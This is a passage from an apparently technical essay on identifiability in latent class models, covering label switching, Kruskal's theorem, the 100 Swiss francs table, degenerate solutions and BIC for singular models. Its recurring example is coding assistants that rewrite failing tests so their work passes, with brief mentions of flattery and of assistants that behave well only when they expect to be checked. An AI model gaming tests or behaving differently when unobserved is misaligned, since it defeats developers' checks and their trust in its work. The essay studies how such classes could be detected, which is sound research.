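This remedy uses knowledge from outside the data, as an example from medical testing shows. Suppose the figures in the example came from a malaria test instead of from coding assistants. They could mean that 70 per cent of patients are infected, and that the test is positive for 90 per cent of the infected and 20 per cent of the healthy. They could also mean that 30 per cent are infected, and that the test is positive for 20 per cent of the infected and 90 per cent of the healthy. The two accounts are relabelled copies, but they have different implications for who needs treatment. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* discusses using constraints and informative priors to obtain a solution when the data alone don't determine one. A natural constraint here is that infected people test positive more often than healthy people, which doctors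 can assume because they know what the test was designed to detect.

We can therefore number a class consistently without knowing what it is. Xiao, Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2025), in *Bayesian Identification and Estimation of Growth Mixture Models*, fitted three classes to the reading scores of 405 American children. They named the classes "Early Bloomers", "Rapid Catch-Up Learners" and "Steady Progressors" after looking at the average progress curve of each. Readers can check these names against the curves, but the names don't explain why the children progressed as they did. *ADHD and reification* discusses the "nominal fallacy" of believing that we have explained a set of behaviours by naming it. "Aligned" is an especially risky name for a class, because it sounds like a description of behaviour but makes a claim about goals. *Illusory Essences* advises psychologists to consider unfamiliar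 labels for their constructs, since familiar words can seem better defined than they are. For the assistants, "class with a rewriting rate of 0.9" would be a clumsy name, but it would be safe because it describes only behaviour.

A well-labelled class also need not match the types the researcher had in mind. Jasra and colleagues analysed the heights of 454 plants of two known types. Relabelling removed the switching, but the larger class made up 80 per cent of the plants, compared with 57 per cent in C. R. Rao's original analysis. The average heights of the two classes differed by less than two millimetres. Jasra and colleagues conclude that the relabelling worked and showed how well a single class could explain the heights.

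Which class of assistants is aligned depends on what the developer wants, even if the observer recovers both classes exactly, knows which class every assistant belongs to, and keeps the numbering fixed. Suppose one class rewrites failing tests with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. If the tests are correct and the developer wants working programs, the second class may be the aligned one. But if the developer has changed what the programs are supposed to do, and the failing tests still check for the old behaviour, then the developer wants the assistants to update the tests, and the first class is behaving as intended.

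Both stories fit the same table, with identical rows, shares and profiles, but their verdicts are opposite. No calculation that uses only the table can return the right verdict in both cases, however many assistants or repeated runs the table includes. An analyst can use an ordering constraint to put the class with the lower rewriting rate first and label it "aligned", but the connection between rewriting and alignment then comes from the analyst rather than the table. The observer needs to know what the developer wanted and whether the tests were correct.

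That information would show which class behaves as intended on these tests, but not which class has the intended goal. An assistant may leave correct tests unchanged because it wants the program to work, or because it expects someone to check its changes. Anyone who calls its class aligned is predicting what it would do if nobody checked.

### What carries over to goals

The same symmetry holds when a reward function generates each class profile. The method Sheng and colleagues applied to mice could have listed its three reward functions in any of six orders, and the researchers would still have had to look at each one to interpret it.

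Averaging over the labellings can produce a goal that no class has. Of the two kinds of coding assistant described earlier, one scored repairing, reporting and rewriting at 2, 1 and 0, and the other scored them at 1, 0 and 2. If a Bayesian analysis averages these scores over both labellings, each class appears to score repairing at 1.5, reporting at 0.5 and rewriting at 1. An assistant with those scores would prefer repairing to rewriting and rewriting to reporting, which is true of neither kind. The remedies are the same as for any latent class model.

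Label switching doesn't arise when an observer compares one system with a list of named reference systems, because exchanging two profiles would change the observer's predictions for those two reference systems. Even when the classes are unknown, a safety researcher can often ask questions that don't depend on the labels, such as whether any class has a higher score for rewriting a correct test than for repairing the fault, and which assistants belong to that class.

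But the answers to such questions are only as reliable as the inference from profile to reward function. The same choices can fit an agent that pursues one reward badly or an agent that pursues the opposite reward well. A population split between opposite preferences can also look indifferent if each member makes only one comparison. Relabelling can't resolve either ambiguity, because the competing explanations involve different goals.

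## How many choices per respondent are needed

The journal table has rival solutions because the survey asks each person too few questions. Statisticians have worked out how many questions a given number of classes requires. For AI systems, their results set a minimum number of *linked choices*, which are choices known to come from the same respondent.

### Two choices are too few

Suppose that many coding assistants each face two failing tests. Half of them rewrite the first test, half rewrite the second, and 34 per cent rewrite both. A two-class model of this table has five unknown parameters, because it needs one class share and two rewriting probabilities for each class. The table has four cells, but their frequencies add up to 1, so only three can vary freely. Three equations can't determine five unknowns, and very different models fit exactly:

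| | Class shares | First class rewrites tests 1 and 2 | Second class rewrites tests 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.05 and 0.30 |
| Model 3 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.958 and 0.958 | 0.304 and 0.304 |

In Model 1, half of the assistants are frequent rewriters. In Model 3, only 30 per cent are, but they rewrite almost every time. In Model 2, the first test detects frequent rewriters much better than the second does.

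Fienberg and colleagues point out that two classes can reproduce every possible table of two yes-or-no items. Because a two-class model can always fit such a table perfectly, a perfect fit is no evidence for any particular two-class explanation.

An analyst might simplify the problem by assuming that each class treats both tests alike, which rules out Model 2 but not Models 1 and 3. That leaves three unknowns but only two equations, which come from the proportions of assistants that rewrite no tests, one test or both. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) notes that the likelihood then has a ridge of almost equally good parameter values, and that neither maximum likelihood nor Bayesian inference can recover the true values, however large the sample.

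### What a third choice adds

Suppose every assistant also faces a third failing test, and each class in Models 1 and 3 treats it like the other two. Model 1 then predicts that 26 per cent of assistants rewrite all three tests, and Model 3 predicts about 28.4 per cent. With roughly 1,400 assistants, this gap would be two standard errors.

The rest of the table distinguishes Model 1 from Model 3 much more clearly. Half of the assistants rewrite an odd number of tests (one or three) under Model 1, compared with 59 per cent under Model 3, and about 110 assistants are enough to make that gap two standard errors wide. An even simpler check distinguishes Model 2 from the other two. Its classes differ by 0.9 on the first test and 0.4 on the second, so the first test's covariance with the third should be more than twice the second test's. Under Models 1 and 3, the two covariances would be equal.

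Three items can determine the parameters of any two-class model in which the classes differ on every item. For the first two items, the earlier covariance formula gives c₁₂ = s(1 − s)d₁d₂, where s is the first class's share and each d is the difference between the classes on one item. The other two pairs have similar formulas. A third item also provides a three-way quantity. Score each answer as 1 for yes and 0 for no, subtract the item's average, multiply the three results for each respondent, and take the average over all respondents. The accounting equations give

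t = s(1 − s)(1 − 2s)d₁d₂d₃

and therefore

t² / (c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃) = (1 − 2s)² / (s(1 − s))

The unknown differences cancel, so the data determine the share. In a table generated by Model 3, t is about 0.0236 and every covariance is 0.09. The left side is then about 0.76, which gives s = 0.3 or s = 0.7, the same solution with the class numbers swapped. Once the share is known, the covariances give the differences, and the averages then give the profiles.

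The estimate can still be poor. Madansky's example also had three items and two classes, and a useful estimate of the class share would take hundreds of thousands of respondents.

### Kruskal's theorem

Joseph Kruskal found a general condition for three items in the 1970s. Each item has a matrix with one row per class, containing that class's probability of each answer. In Model 1, the matrix for a failing test has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The *Kruskal rank* of a matrix is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The failing-test matrix has Kruskal rank 2. If both classes had the same probabilities on some test, the two rows of its matrix would be equal and the Kruskal rank would be 1.

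Suppose that there are r classes, all with positive shares, and that the three matrices have Kruskal ranks k₁, k₂ and k₃. Kruskal's theorem, as Allman and colleagues apply it to latent class models, guarantees that the shares and profiles are identifiable if

k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2r + 2

For Model 1 with three tests, both sides of Kruskal's condition equal 6. With three classes, the Kruskal ranks would need to sum to at least 8. A yes-or-no item has only two columns, so its rank can't exceed 2, and the ranks of three such items sum to at most 6.

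Allman and colleagues get around this limit by treating several items as one. Two yes-or-no items have four possible joint answers, so a matrix for the pair can have a Kruskal rank of 4. With five items, an analyst can form two pairs and leave one item alone. For four classes the ranks can then add up to 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, which is exactly what the theorem requires. The general rule is that r classes are generically identifiable from

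2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

yes-or-no items, where the brackets mean rounding up. Three or four classes need five items, and eight classes need seven.

Items with more options carry more information. If each item has κ options, the logarithm in the rule has base κ. When an assistant has three options in each situation (repair the fault, report it or rewrite the test), three situations are enough for three classes and five for nine. These results assume that the analyst already knows the number of classes.

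### Why counting parameters is not enough

A simpler method is to count parameters. A model isn't identifiable if it has more parameters than the table has free frequencies. But a model with fewer parameters can also be unidentifiable, as Goodman discovered in 1974 with a model of three classes and four yes-or-no items. It has 3 × 4 + 2 = 14 parameters and the table has 15 free frequencies, but the distributions the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions. This leaves one dimension of the parameters undetermined, so a typical solution lies on a continuous curve of solutions that all predict the same data.

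The problem is easiest to see when each class treats all four items alike. Here are two accounts of assistants that each face four failing tests:

| | Class shares | Probability of rewriting each test |
|---|---|---|
| First account | 0.14, 0.72 and 0.14 | 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 |
| Second account | 0.045, 0.70 and 0.255 | 0.92, 0.56 and 0.26 |

The two accounts give the same probability for every row, apart from rounding in the second account's shares. In both, for example, 10.3 per cent of assistants rewrite all four tests. But the highest rewriting rate is 0.8 in one account and 0.92 in the other, and the class with that rate is about three times as large in the first. In this special case, only the number of rewritten tests matters, so we can detect the ambiguity by counting five unknowns against four free frequencies. If the probabilities can vary from test to test, the ambiguity remains even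 though there are 14 parameters and 15 frequencies.

Adding a fifth test raises the ranks to 3, 3 and 2, which satisfies Kruskal's condition. The two accounts then make slightly different predictions. An odd number of rewrites occurs in 50.0 per cent of cases under the first and 50.6 per cent under the second. It would take about 25,000 assistants for that difference to equal two standard errors.

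Catalisano, Geramita and Gimigliano (2008) proved in *Secant Varieties of P^1 × ··· × P^1 (n-times) Are Not Defective* that Goodman's model is the only one with yes-or-no items whose dimension is lower than the count predicts. *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms* (2016) lists further exceptions for items with more options. For instance, a model with five classes and three items that have four, four and three options has 44 parameters and 47 free frequencies, but infinitely many sets of parameter values typically fit the same frequencies.

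A model can also have the right dimension and still have more than one solution. Bocci and Chiantini (2011), in *On the identifiability of binary Segre products*, showed that this happens with five classes and five yes-or-no items. That model has 29 parameters and 31 free frequencies, but its equations typically have exactly two solutions, even after relabelled copies are treated as one. The proof allows complex numbers, which can't be probabilities. Angelini, Bocci and Chiantini (2016), in *Real identifiability vs complex identifiability*, found that there can be two, one or no real solutions, and that each case covers more than a negligible set of tables. A real second solution is a rival only if all its shares and probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

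### Five items and a million personas

Song and Hong (2026) had exactly these numbers to work with in *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*. They analysed one million AI-generated descriptions of fictional Korean people from a dataset released by NVIDIA. Each description is a respondent, and the five items record whether it mentions watching online video, sharing content on social media, playing digital games, reading digital publications and listening to digital audio.

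Five yes-or-no items have 32 possible combinations of answers and therefore 31 free frequencies. A six-class model would have 35 parameters (five free shares and 30 probabilities), so Song and Hong ruled it out before fitting anything. They used the five-class model, which has 29 parameters, only as an auxiliary check because it was close to the limit. Bocci and Chiantini's result is a stronger reason for caution, since the model with five classes and five items is the case with two solutions.

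When Song and Hong fitted five classes, the algorithm reached the best likelihood only once in many random starts, and they warn that the solution may be unstable. The existence of two exact solutions doesn't explain this by itself, because both would have the same likelihood. Song and Hong chose four classes, partly because the fifth added no new combination of activities. Four is also the largest number of classes that Allman and colleagues' rule supports with five items.

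The four classes are a "low-mention" class with 73.3 per cent of the descriptions and three smaller ones centred on viewing, reading and listening. Recovering the classes didn't settle which class each description belongs to. The average probability that a description assigned to a class truly belonged there ranged from 0.68 to 0.83 across the classes. A developer who had recovered the goal classes of a million assistants could face the same difficulty when deciding which assistants to withdraw, and would need more choices from each one.

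### The exceptional set

The simplest exception to generic identifiability is an item on which two classes don't differ. Suppose that the third failing test is so confusing that all assistants rewrite it with probability 0.5. The third test then adds no information to the first two, and Models 1 and 3 predict the same frequency for every row of the three-item table. The Kruskal ranks are 2, 2 and 1, and the formula for the share can't be used because two of the covariances are zero.

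The parameter values that make an item this uninformative have measure zero, but the values close to them do not. If assistants in the two classes of Model 1 rewrite the third test with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, the parameters are identifiable, but the researcher would need about 4,000 assistants, instead of 110, to distinguish equal shares from shares of 0.3 and 0.7. In Song and Hong's solution, the viewing and reading classes mention games in 12.4 and 12.5 per cent of descriptions, so that item barely helps to distinguish them.

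The same reasoning gives a requirement for any number of classes. If two classes differ on only two items, their members' combined answers to those items form a two-by-two table that many pairs of classes could have produced. The other items don't help identify the right pair, because both classes answer them alike. So unless some answers are certain, every two classes must differ on at least three items. A test suite with 50 situations could fail this requirement if two goals lead to different choices in only two of them.

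Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali (2018) proved in *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* that r classes are always identifiable from 2r − 1 yes-or-no items if no two classes have the same probability of a yes on any of those items. With fewer such items, some models are not identifiable. The two accounts of four failing tests are an example, since three classes need five items.

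The guarantee requires many more items than the generic results do. *From non Defectivity to Identifiability* (Casarotti and Mella, 2019) brought the generic limit close to what parameter counting allows. The table gives the largest number of classes each criterion allows.

| Yes-or-no items | Parameter counting allows | Allman and colleagues' rule | Casarotti and Mella | Always identifiable if all classes differ on every item |
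|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | – | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 16 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| 10 | 93 | 16 | 92 | 5 |

A researcher with ten items can hope to recover 92 classes if they accept the exceptions that generic identifiability allows, but only five if they require strict identifiability. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) calls the distinction negligible for practical data analysis, and Allman and colleagues similarly argue that an analyst is unlikely to run into the exceptional set. Tahmasebi and colleagues disagree for at least one field, population genetics, where many of the observed variables have exactly the same distribution in every subpopulation, so the true parameters do lie in a set of measure zero.

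AI systems may be more like the genetic case. Exceptions of measure zero are unlikely to matter if nothing pushes the parameters towards them, but assistants with different goals may handle most ordinary situations the same way, and training may strengthen that agreement. The stricter rule is therefore safer for planning an experiment. A researcher who expects three goal classes should look for at least five situations in which each class would choose differently from the other two. Ninety situations chosen without regard to the goals might include fewer than five of these.

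### Collecting linked choices from an AI system

All of these numbers are for choices by one respondent. If a company's logs contain only one or two relevant choices per conversation, even a billion unconnected conversations won't distinguish two classes of run, unless some choices are certain. The researcher needs at least three choices from the same run, which can come from separate copies of that run.

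When the respondents are separately trained models, the researcher can attribute choices from different conversations to the same model and can repeat the same situation. If models in the same class rewrite a certain test with the same probability, and that probability differs between classes, then 2r − 1 independent attempts per model identify r classes. Two classes need three attempts, and three classes need five.

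However, members of the same class may differ from one another. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge whether each of 250 candidate answers agreed with a reference answer, ten times under each of three prompt conditions. Each candidate answer was in effect a respondent, its ten ratings were the items, and the two classes were correct and incorrect answers. A judge accepted some incorrect answers almost every time and others almost never, so ratings of the same answer were correlated within a class, which violates local independence.

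If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same answer, N ratings give as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. When Zhang and Martinez ignored the correlation, their 95 per cent intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value based on human labels in all 42 settings.

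They then added ρ to the model as an unknown, assuming that acceptance rates within each class follow a beta distribution. The model now has four parameters, and four ratings provide four free frequencies, but two different solutions can fit them. Five ratings are generically enough. Assistants that share a goal could vary in the same way, with some rewriting a test more readily than others, so a researcher who repeats one test should plan for at least five attempts rather than three.

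A goal may also consist of several traits that vary separately. Suppose an assistant can be hasty or patient, and can flatter users or not, which makes four classes. Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, study models with several such hidden yes-or-no variables. They prove that each variable must affect at least three of the observed items. If only two situations reveal flattery, having ten that reveal haste doesn't meet this requirement.

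In one simulation, Lee and Gu tried to recover which of eight items depended on which of three hidden variables. When the design met their conditions for identifiability, the average number of errors fell from 1.90 with 1,000 respondents to 1.48 with 10,000. When one variable affected too few items, the error count stayed at about 4.

Which traits each situation tests matters as well as the number of situations. Suppose that 40 per cent of assistants are hasty, 40 per cent flatter users, and the traits are unrelated, so 16 per cent have both. If choices in every situation that reveals flattery also depend on haste, Lee and Gu's analysis implies that another model could fit the same data with 24 per cent having both traits. This model swaps the labels "flattering" and "non-flattering" among the hasty assistants only. A researcher using it would wrongly conclude that haste and flattery go together.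 Including situations where choices depend on flattery alone would prevent this mistake.

In Lee and Gu's result, such a design needs only 2K + 1 items for K traits, provided the items are suitable. Three binary traits make eight classes, so the design would need seven items, whereas Tahmasebi and colleagues' general guarantee requires 15.

Outside information reduces the number further. Zhang and Martinez show that two ratings per answer are enough if people label a suitable random subset of the answers as correct or incorrect. To study goals, researchers could get the class profiles in advance from reference systems. A single choice per respondent can then determine the shares of two classes. If one reference system rewrites a test with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2, an overall rewrite rate of 0.69 implies shares of 0.7 and 0.3. But if the population also contains a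 third class, these shares will be wrong, and a single choice per respondent can't reveal the error.

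## Symmetric data and degenerate solutions

When respondents make too few linked choices, many parameter values predict the same data. Symmetric data can cause a different problem, in which several solutions make different predictions but fit the data equally well. The best-known example has both problems. In 2005, the mathematician Bernd Sturmfels gave his students at ETH Zürich a small table and offered 100 Swiss francs for proving which two-class model fits it best.

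### The 100 Swiss francs table

Sturmfels's table came from a problem about matching DNA sequences, but it could also describe 40 coding assistants that each face two failing tests. For each test, an assistant can repair the fault, report the failure, rewrite the test or skip it. The rows show the choice on the first test and the columns show the choice on the second.

| | Repair | Report | Rewrite | Skip |
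|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Report | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Rewrite | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Skip | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All four options are equally popular. Sixteen assistants choose the same option twice, compared with the ten we would expect if the two choices were unrelated. The table has no other pattern, and we could reorder the options without changing it.

Fienberg and colleagues fitted two classes to this table from many starting points and found seven peaks of the likelihood. Three of them tie for the highest. Each of the three divides the options into two pairs, with one class favouring each pair:

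| | One class favours | The other class favours |
|---|---|---|
| First solution | repair, report | rewrite, skip |
| Second solution | repair, rewrite | report, skip |
| Third solution | repair, skip | report, rewrite |

The fitted count is 3 when both choices come from the same pair and 2 when they come from different pairs. In the third solution, for example, the rows of the fitted table are 3 2 2 3, 2 3 3 2, 2 3 3 2 and 3 2 2 3.

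An analyst who found only the first solution might conclude that half of the assistants are honest and half evade the problem. From the second, the analyst might instead conclude that some assistants want the test to pass and others are content to leave it failing. The third has no obvious interpretation, but it fits the data just as well. These solutions aren't relabelled copies of one another, because they group the options differently.

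Each of the other four peaks sets one option against the remaining three. Their log-likelihood is only 0.054 lower, so the data are about 5 per cent less probable under them. An analyst who ran the EM algorithm once could easily stop at one of these peaks and report, for example, a class that favours skipping tests.

The ties follow from the symmetry. A two-class solution can treat all four options alike only if both classes choose completely at random, and in that case the model predicts no link between the choices. To explain the extra matches, it has to favour some options over others. Renaming the options doesn't change the data, so renaming them in the solution gives another solution that fits equally well. There are three ways to divide four options into pairs and four ways to single one out, which accounts for all seven peaks.

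Other symmetric tables also have several equally good solutions. Fienberg and colleagues found six for a table with 1 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere, as if assistants avoided repeating themselves. In a six-option version of the original table, the best solutions set three options against three, which can be done in ten ways. Setting two options against four lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.017.

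### Proving that the three solutions are the best

Finding the same peaks repeatedly doesn't prove that no higher one exists. Zhu, Jiang and Gao (2008), in *Solving the 100 Swiss Francs Problem*, supplied the proof. They first showed that every row and column of the best fitted table must have the same total. Each fitted count then has the form

2.5 × (1 + aᵢ × bⱼ)

where 2.5 is the average count, aᵢ is a score for option i on the first test, bⱼ is a score for option j on the second, and each set of scores adds up to zero. They then proved that, after rescaling, an option must have the same score on both tests, and that all positive scores must be equal, as must all negative ones.

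Only four patterns satisfy these conditions. They set two options against two, three against one, two against one with a neutral option, or one against one with two neutral options. Two against two has the highest likelihood. Zhu and colleagues also solved the equations by computer algebra and found the same four patterns. Their calculation for the five-option version hadn't finished after more than a day.

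The one-against-one pattern is a saddle point, where the likelihood rises in some directions and falls in others. Fienberg and colleagues describe a run of the EM algorithm that converged to it, so the algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't a local maximum.

### Why more data don't settle the question

Each of the seven peaks is also a surface of parameter values. In the first solution, suppose we record only whether an assistant chose from the pair "repair or report". The fitted table then has 30 per cent of assistants choosing from this pair twice, 30 per cent choosing from the other pair twice, and 40 per cent choosing once from each. This is a two-by-two table like the one for the journals, and very different classes can produce it:

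| | Class shares | First class repairs or reports on tests 1 and 2 | Second class repairs or reports on tests 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.72 and 0.72 | 0.28 and 0.28 |
| Account B | 0.17 and 0.83 | 1 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Account C | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.6 | 0 and 0.4 |

Fienberg and colleagues give a formula for the whole surface. If the first class repairs with probability a on the first test and b on the second, its share must be

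1 / (80ab − 20a − 20b + 6)

and the other parameters follow from a and b. In account B, a and b are both 0.5, so the share is 1/6.

The surface arises because two four-option items are too few to determine two classes, whether or not the data are symmetric. The symmetry does cause the three-way tie. A third item would normally shrink each surface to a single point, apart from swapping the class labels. But if the new data were also symmetric across the four options, the best two-class solutions would still be tied.

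Fienberg and colleagues multiplied every count by 10,000, as if there were 400,000 assistants. The seven peaks stay where they were, and the three best solutions remain exactly equal, but every gap in log-likelihood also becomes 10,000 times larger. The lead of the three best solutions over the other four grows from 0.054 to 542, so an analyst can now confidently reject those four.

The larger table would also show that two classes aren't enough. The likelihood-ratio statistic, a common measure of misfit, is about 2.7 for the original table and about 27,000 for the larger one. If the model were correct, we would expect about 4 by chance. Four classes of equal size would fit perfectly if each favoured a different option, choosing it with probability 0.585 and each of the others with probability 0.138. A two-class model has to merge these four classes into two, and the data give no reason to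 merge them in one way rather than another.

Fienberg and colleagues acknowledge that real counts are unlikely to be exactly symmetric, but near symmetry can be even more misleading. Suppose a population consists of those four equal classes, and a researcher samples 400,000 assistants from it. Chance variation in the counts would make some pairings fit better than others. In about half of such samples, the log-likelihoods of any two given pairings would differ by more than 100, which looks like overwhelming evidence for one of them. A second sample could favour a different pairing just as strongly.

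### Probabilities of exactly zero

Account C contains a class that never repairs or reports on the first test. A solution like this is *degenerate*, meaning that some of its parameters take extreme values or have no effect on the data. An estimate of zero may be only one of many values that fit, so a developer who wants to know that a class of assistants never does something harmful may not be able to rely on it.

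Fienberg and colleagues discuss a table of choices on two three-option items, with rows 5 1 1, 1 6 2 and 1 2 6. The best two-class fit appears to be a single table, with rows 5 1 1, 1 4 4 and 1 4 4. One set of parameters that produces this table has a class with a share of 0.61 that never chooses the first option. Another set has a class with a share of 0.72 that chooses the first option 6 per cent of the time on each item. Both sets predict the same data, so the zero in the first set is not evidence that any class avoids the option completely.

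Estimates of zero also appear when the model is identifiable and the true probabilities are well above zero. Allman, Baños Cervantes and colleagues (2017) simulated this in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Latent Class Model through model boundary decomposition*. For each setting, they generated 10,000 samples of answers to three yes-or-no items from two equal classes, and computed the exact maximum likelihood estimate for each sample. The table gives the percentage of samples in which the estimate was on the boundary of the model, where some probabilities are exactly zero.

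| True probability of a yes in the two classes | 50 respondents | 100 respondents | 1,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 51 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 48 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 78 | 62 | 1 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 89 | 88 | 65 |

The second row describes the assistants that rewrite each failing test with probability 0.8 or 0.2. With three tests and 50 assistants, almost half of studies would produce a false zero. With 1,000 assistants the problem disappears for these classes, but not for classes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. For these more similar classes, ten runs of the EM algorithm also failed to find the best solution in more than half of the samples of 1,000 assistants.

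The usual remedy is a Bayesian prior that keeps the estimates away from zero. An estimate might then be 2 per cent instead of zero, but the exact figure depends partly on the prior. A confidence limit is more informative. Suppose we know that 25 assistants belong to the same class, and none of them rewrote a test when given one chance to do so. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the class's rewriting rate is then about 11 per cent. If we also have to infer which assistants belong to the class, the limit should normally be higher.

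### Empty and duplicate classes

A solution can also be degenerate because it has more classes than the data need. Suppose that every assistant rewrites any failing test with probability 2/3, so that there is really only one class. Each assistant faces at least three tests, and an analyst fits two classes that each treat all tests alike. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, work through a case with the same mathematics. The perfect solutions form three line segments:

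- The first class has a share of zero and any rewriting rate, while the second has a rate of 2/3.
- The second class has a share of zero and any rewriting rate, while the first has a rate of 2/3.
- Both classes have a rate of 2/3, and the population can be divided between them in any proportion.

The first two segments contain an *empty class* and the third contains a *duplicate class*. An analyst with a finite sample rarely sees either case exactly. The software is more likely to report a small class with a strange profile, or two classes that differ slightly, and the analyst could mistake either result for a discovery.

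Such solutions are *singular points*, where small changes to some parameters have no effect on the predicted data, to a first approximation. The log-likelihood normally has a rounded peak at the best solution, and statisticians use the peak's curvature to calculate standard errors. At a singular point, the peak is flat in at least one direction, so that calculation fails.

### Choosing the number of classes

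These flat directions cause trouble when an analyst compares models with different numbers of classes. A model with more classes always fits at least as well, so the usual criteria add a penalty for each parameter:

AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2 × number of parameters

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + log(number of respondents) × number of parameters

To choose the number of classes with the Akaike information criterion (AIC) or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the analyst fits models with one class, two classes and so on, then chooses the one with the lowest score. *Sparse Latent Class Analysis For Dichotomous Responses* (2026) still uses BIC this way.

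The penalty in BIC comes from an approximation to the average probability of the data over all parameter values, weighted by a prior. In an ordinary model, the values that fit well lie in a region around the best solution. This region shrinks at the same rate in every direction as the sample grows, so each parameter adds the same amount to the penalty. But if a model has one class too many, the values that fit well lie around whole lines or surfaces. They take up more of the parameter space, so the average falls more slowly than the BIC formula implies.

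Drton and Plummer measured the difference for a mixture of two bell curves, which has three parameters. When the data came from two curves, twice the logarithm of the average fell by 2.98 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the sample size, close to the 3 that BIC uses. When the data came from a single curve, it fell by only 1.62, and the theory of singular models predicts 1.5. BIC therefore penalises the two-curve model about twice as heavily as it should when one curve is enough.

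An analyst choosing the number of classes can't avoid singular points. If three classes are enough, the true distribution is a singular point of the four-class model, so the standard approximation fails in the comparison the analyst needs to make between three and four classes. The usual likelihood-ratio test for an extra class has the same problem, because it also assumes the likelihood has a rounded peak.

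In small samples, the excessive penalty can hide real classes. Drton and Plummer simulated answers to eight yes-or-no items from four classes, which ranged in size from about 5 per cent to 71 per cent of respondents. With 200 respondents, BIC chose the correct number of classes in 4 of 100 samples and chose two or three classes in the rest. Their corrected criterion, which reduces the penalty for singular models, was right in 47 samples. With 500 respondents, BIC was right in 47 samples and the corrected criterion in 97.

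This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for a rare goal class. If ten assistants out of 200 have a dangerous goal, a low BIC for a model with two or three classes is poor evidence that no such group exists. The correction also depends on a prior for the class shares. With a uniform prior, it nearly always gave six classes, the most that Drton and Plummer allowed.

### Nineteen classes and counting

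Large datasets often have the opposite problem. Fienberg and colleagues analysed about 21,600 sets of answers from the National Long Term Care Survey, which asked elderly Americans about 16 everyday activities, such as dressing, cooking and managing money. They fitted models with 2 to 20 classes. BIC was lowest for 19 classes, at 262,165, against 262,172 for 18 and 262,210 for 20. AIC was still falling at 20 classes, so selecting by AIC would have led to an even larger model.

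The extra classes did improve the fit. The most common row of answers occurred 3,853 times. The two-class model predicted only 827 occurrences, and the 19-class model predicted 3,823. But a good fit doesn't show that there are 19 kinds of elderly people. BIC tends to penalise unneeded classes too heavily, so its treatment of singular points can't explain why it selects so many. More likely, the answers depend on each other within classes, or disability varies by degree. Fienberg and colleagues report that a related model, which represents each person as a mixture of types, seems to need far fewer dimensions.

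The curvature of the likelihood gives another reason for caution. The condition number of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, compares the curvature in the steepest and flattest directions. For the long-term care data, it was about 2,000 with two classes and 2 billion with 19, but it exceeded 10¹⁸ with 11, 13, 14, 15 and 17. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so standard errors based on those five matrices would be meaningless. All of these models are identifiable in theory, but in some directions the parameters can change a great deal with almost no effect on the fit.

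Small models can have this problem too. Fienberg and colleagues fitted two classes to records of four influenza outbreaks among 263 people in Michigan. The model was identifiable and fit the data very closely, but one standard fitting algorithm became unstable because the matrix it used to measure curvature was nearly singular. A modified algorithm removed the instability. An analyst who sees unstable estimates should therefore try another algorithm before concluding that the classes are the cause.

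Researchers can avoid adding classes indefinitely by deciding in advance what would count as a useful class. For their million synthetic personas, Song and Hong expected statistical tests to favour extra classes even when the improvement was negligible. They therefore decided before the analysis that a new class had to show a new combination of activities, not just divide an existing class by how much its members mentioned or isolate a few unusual rows. In a study of goals, the equivalent rule would accept a new class only if it changed which option some assistants prefer, not just how consistently they choose it. Such a rule needs an exception for rare but dangerous behaviour, since a class of a few unusual rows may be what the researcher is looking for.

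Another approach is to check what each model leaves unexplained. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Latent Class Models with Ordinal Categorical Data* (Qing, 2026) proposes a test based on the largest singular value of the normalised residuals, which measures the strongest remaining pattern in the data. The analyst tries successive numbers of classes until no substantial pattern remains. Qing proves that this procedure finds the correct number as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the latent class model is true for some number of classes, and the long-term care data suggest that this can be a strong assumption.

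### When tests of an AI system produce symmetric data

A researcher can create symmetric data without noticing. Language models may favour an option because of its position in a list, so researchers often *counterbalance* the options by showing them in different orders equally often. This is good practice, but it becomes a problem if the analyst then codes the answers by position.

Suppose that all the assistants have the same goal. On any failing test, each assistant repairs the fault with probability 0.585 and chooses each of the other three options with probability 0.138, regardless of position. The researcher picks a random order of options for each assistant and uses it for both tests, but records only the position of each chosen option (first, second, third or fourth). For 40 assistants, the expected table is exactly the Swiss francs table, with positions in place of options.

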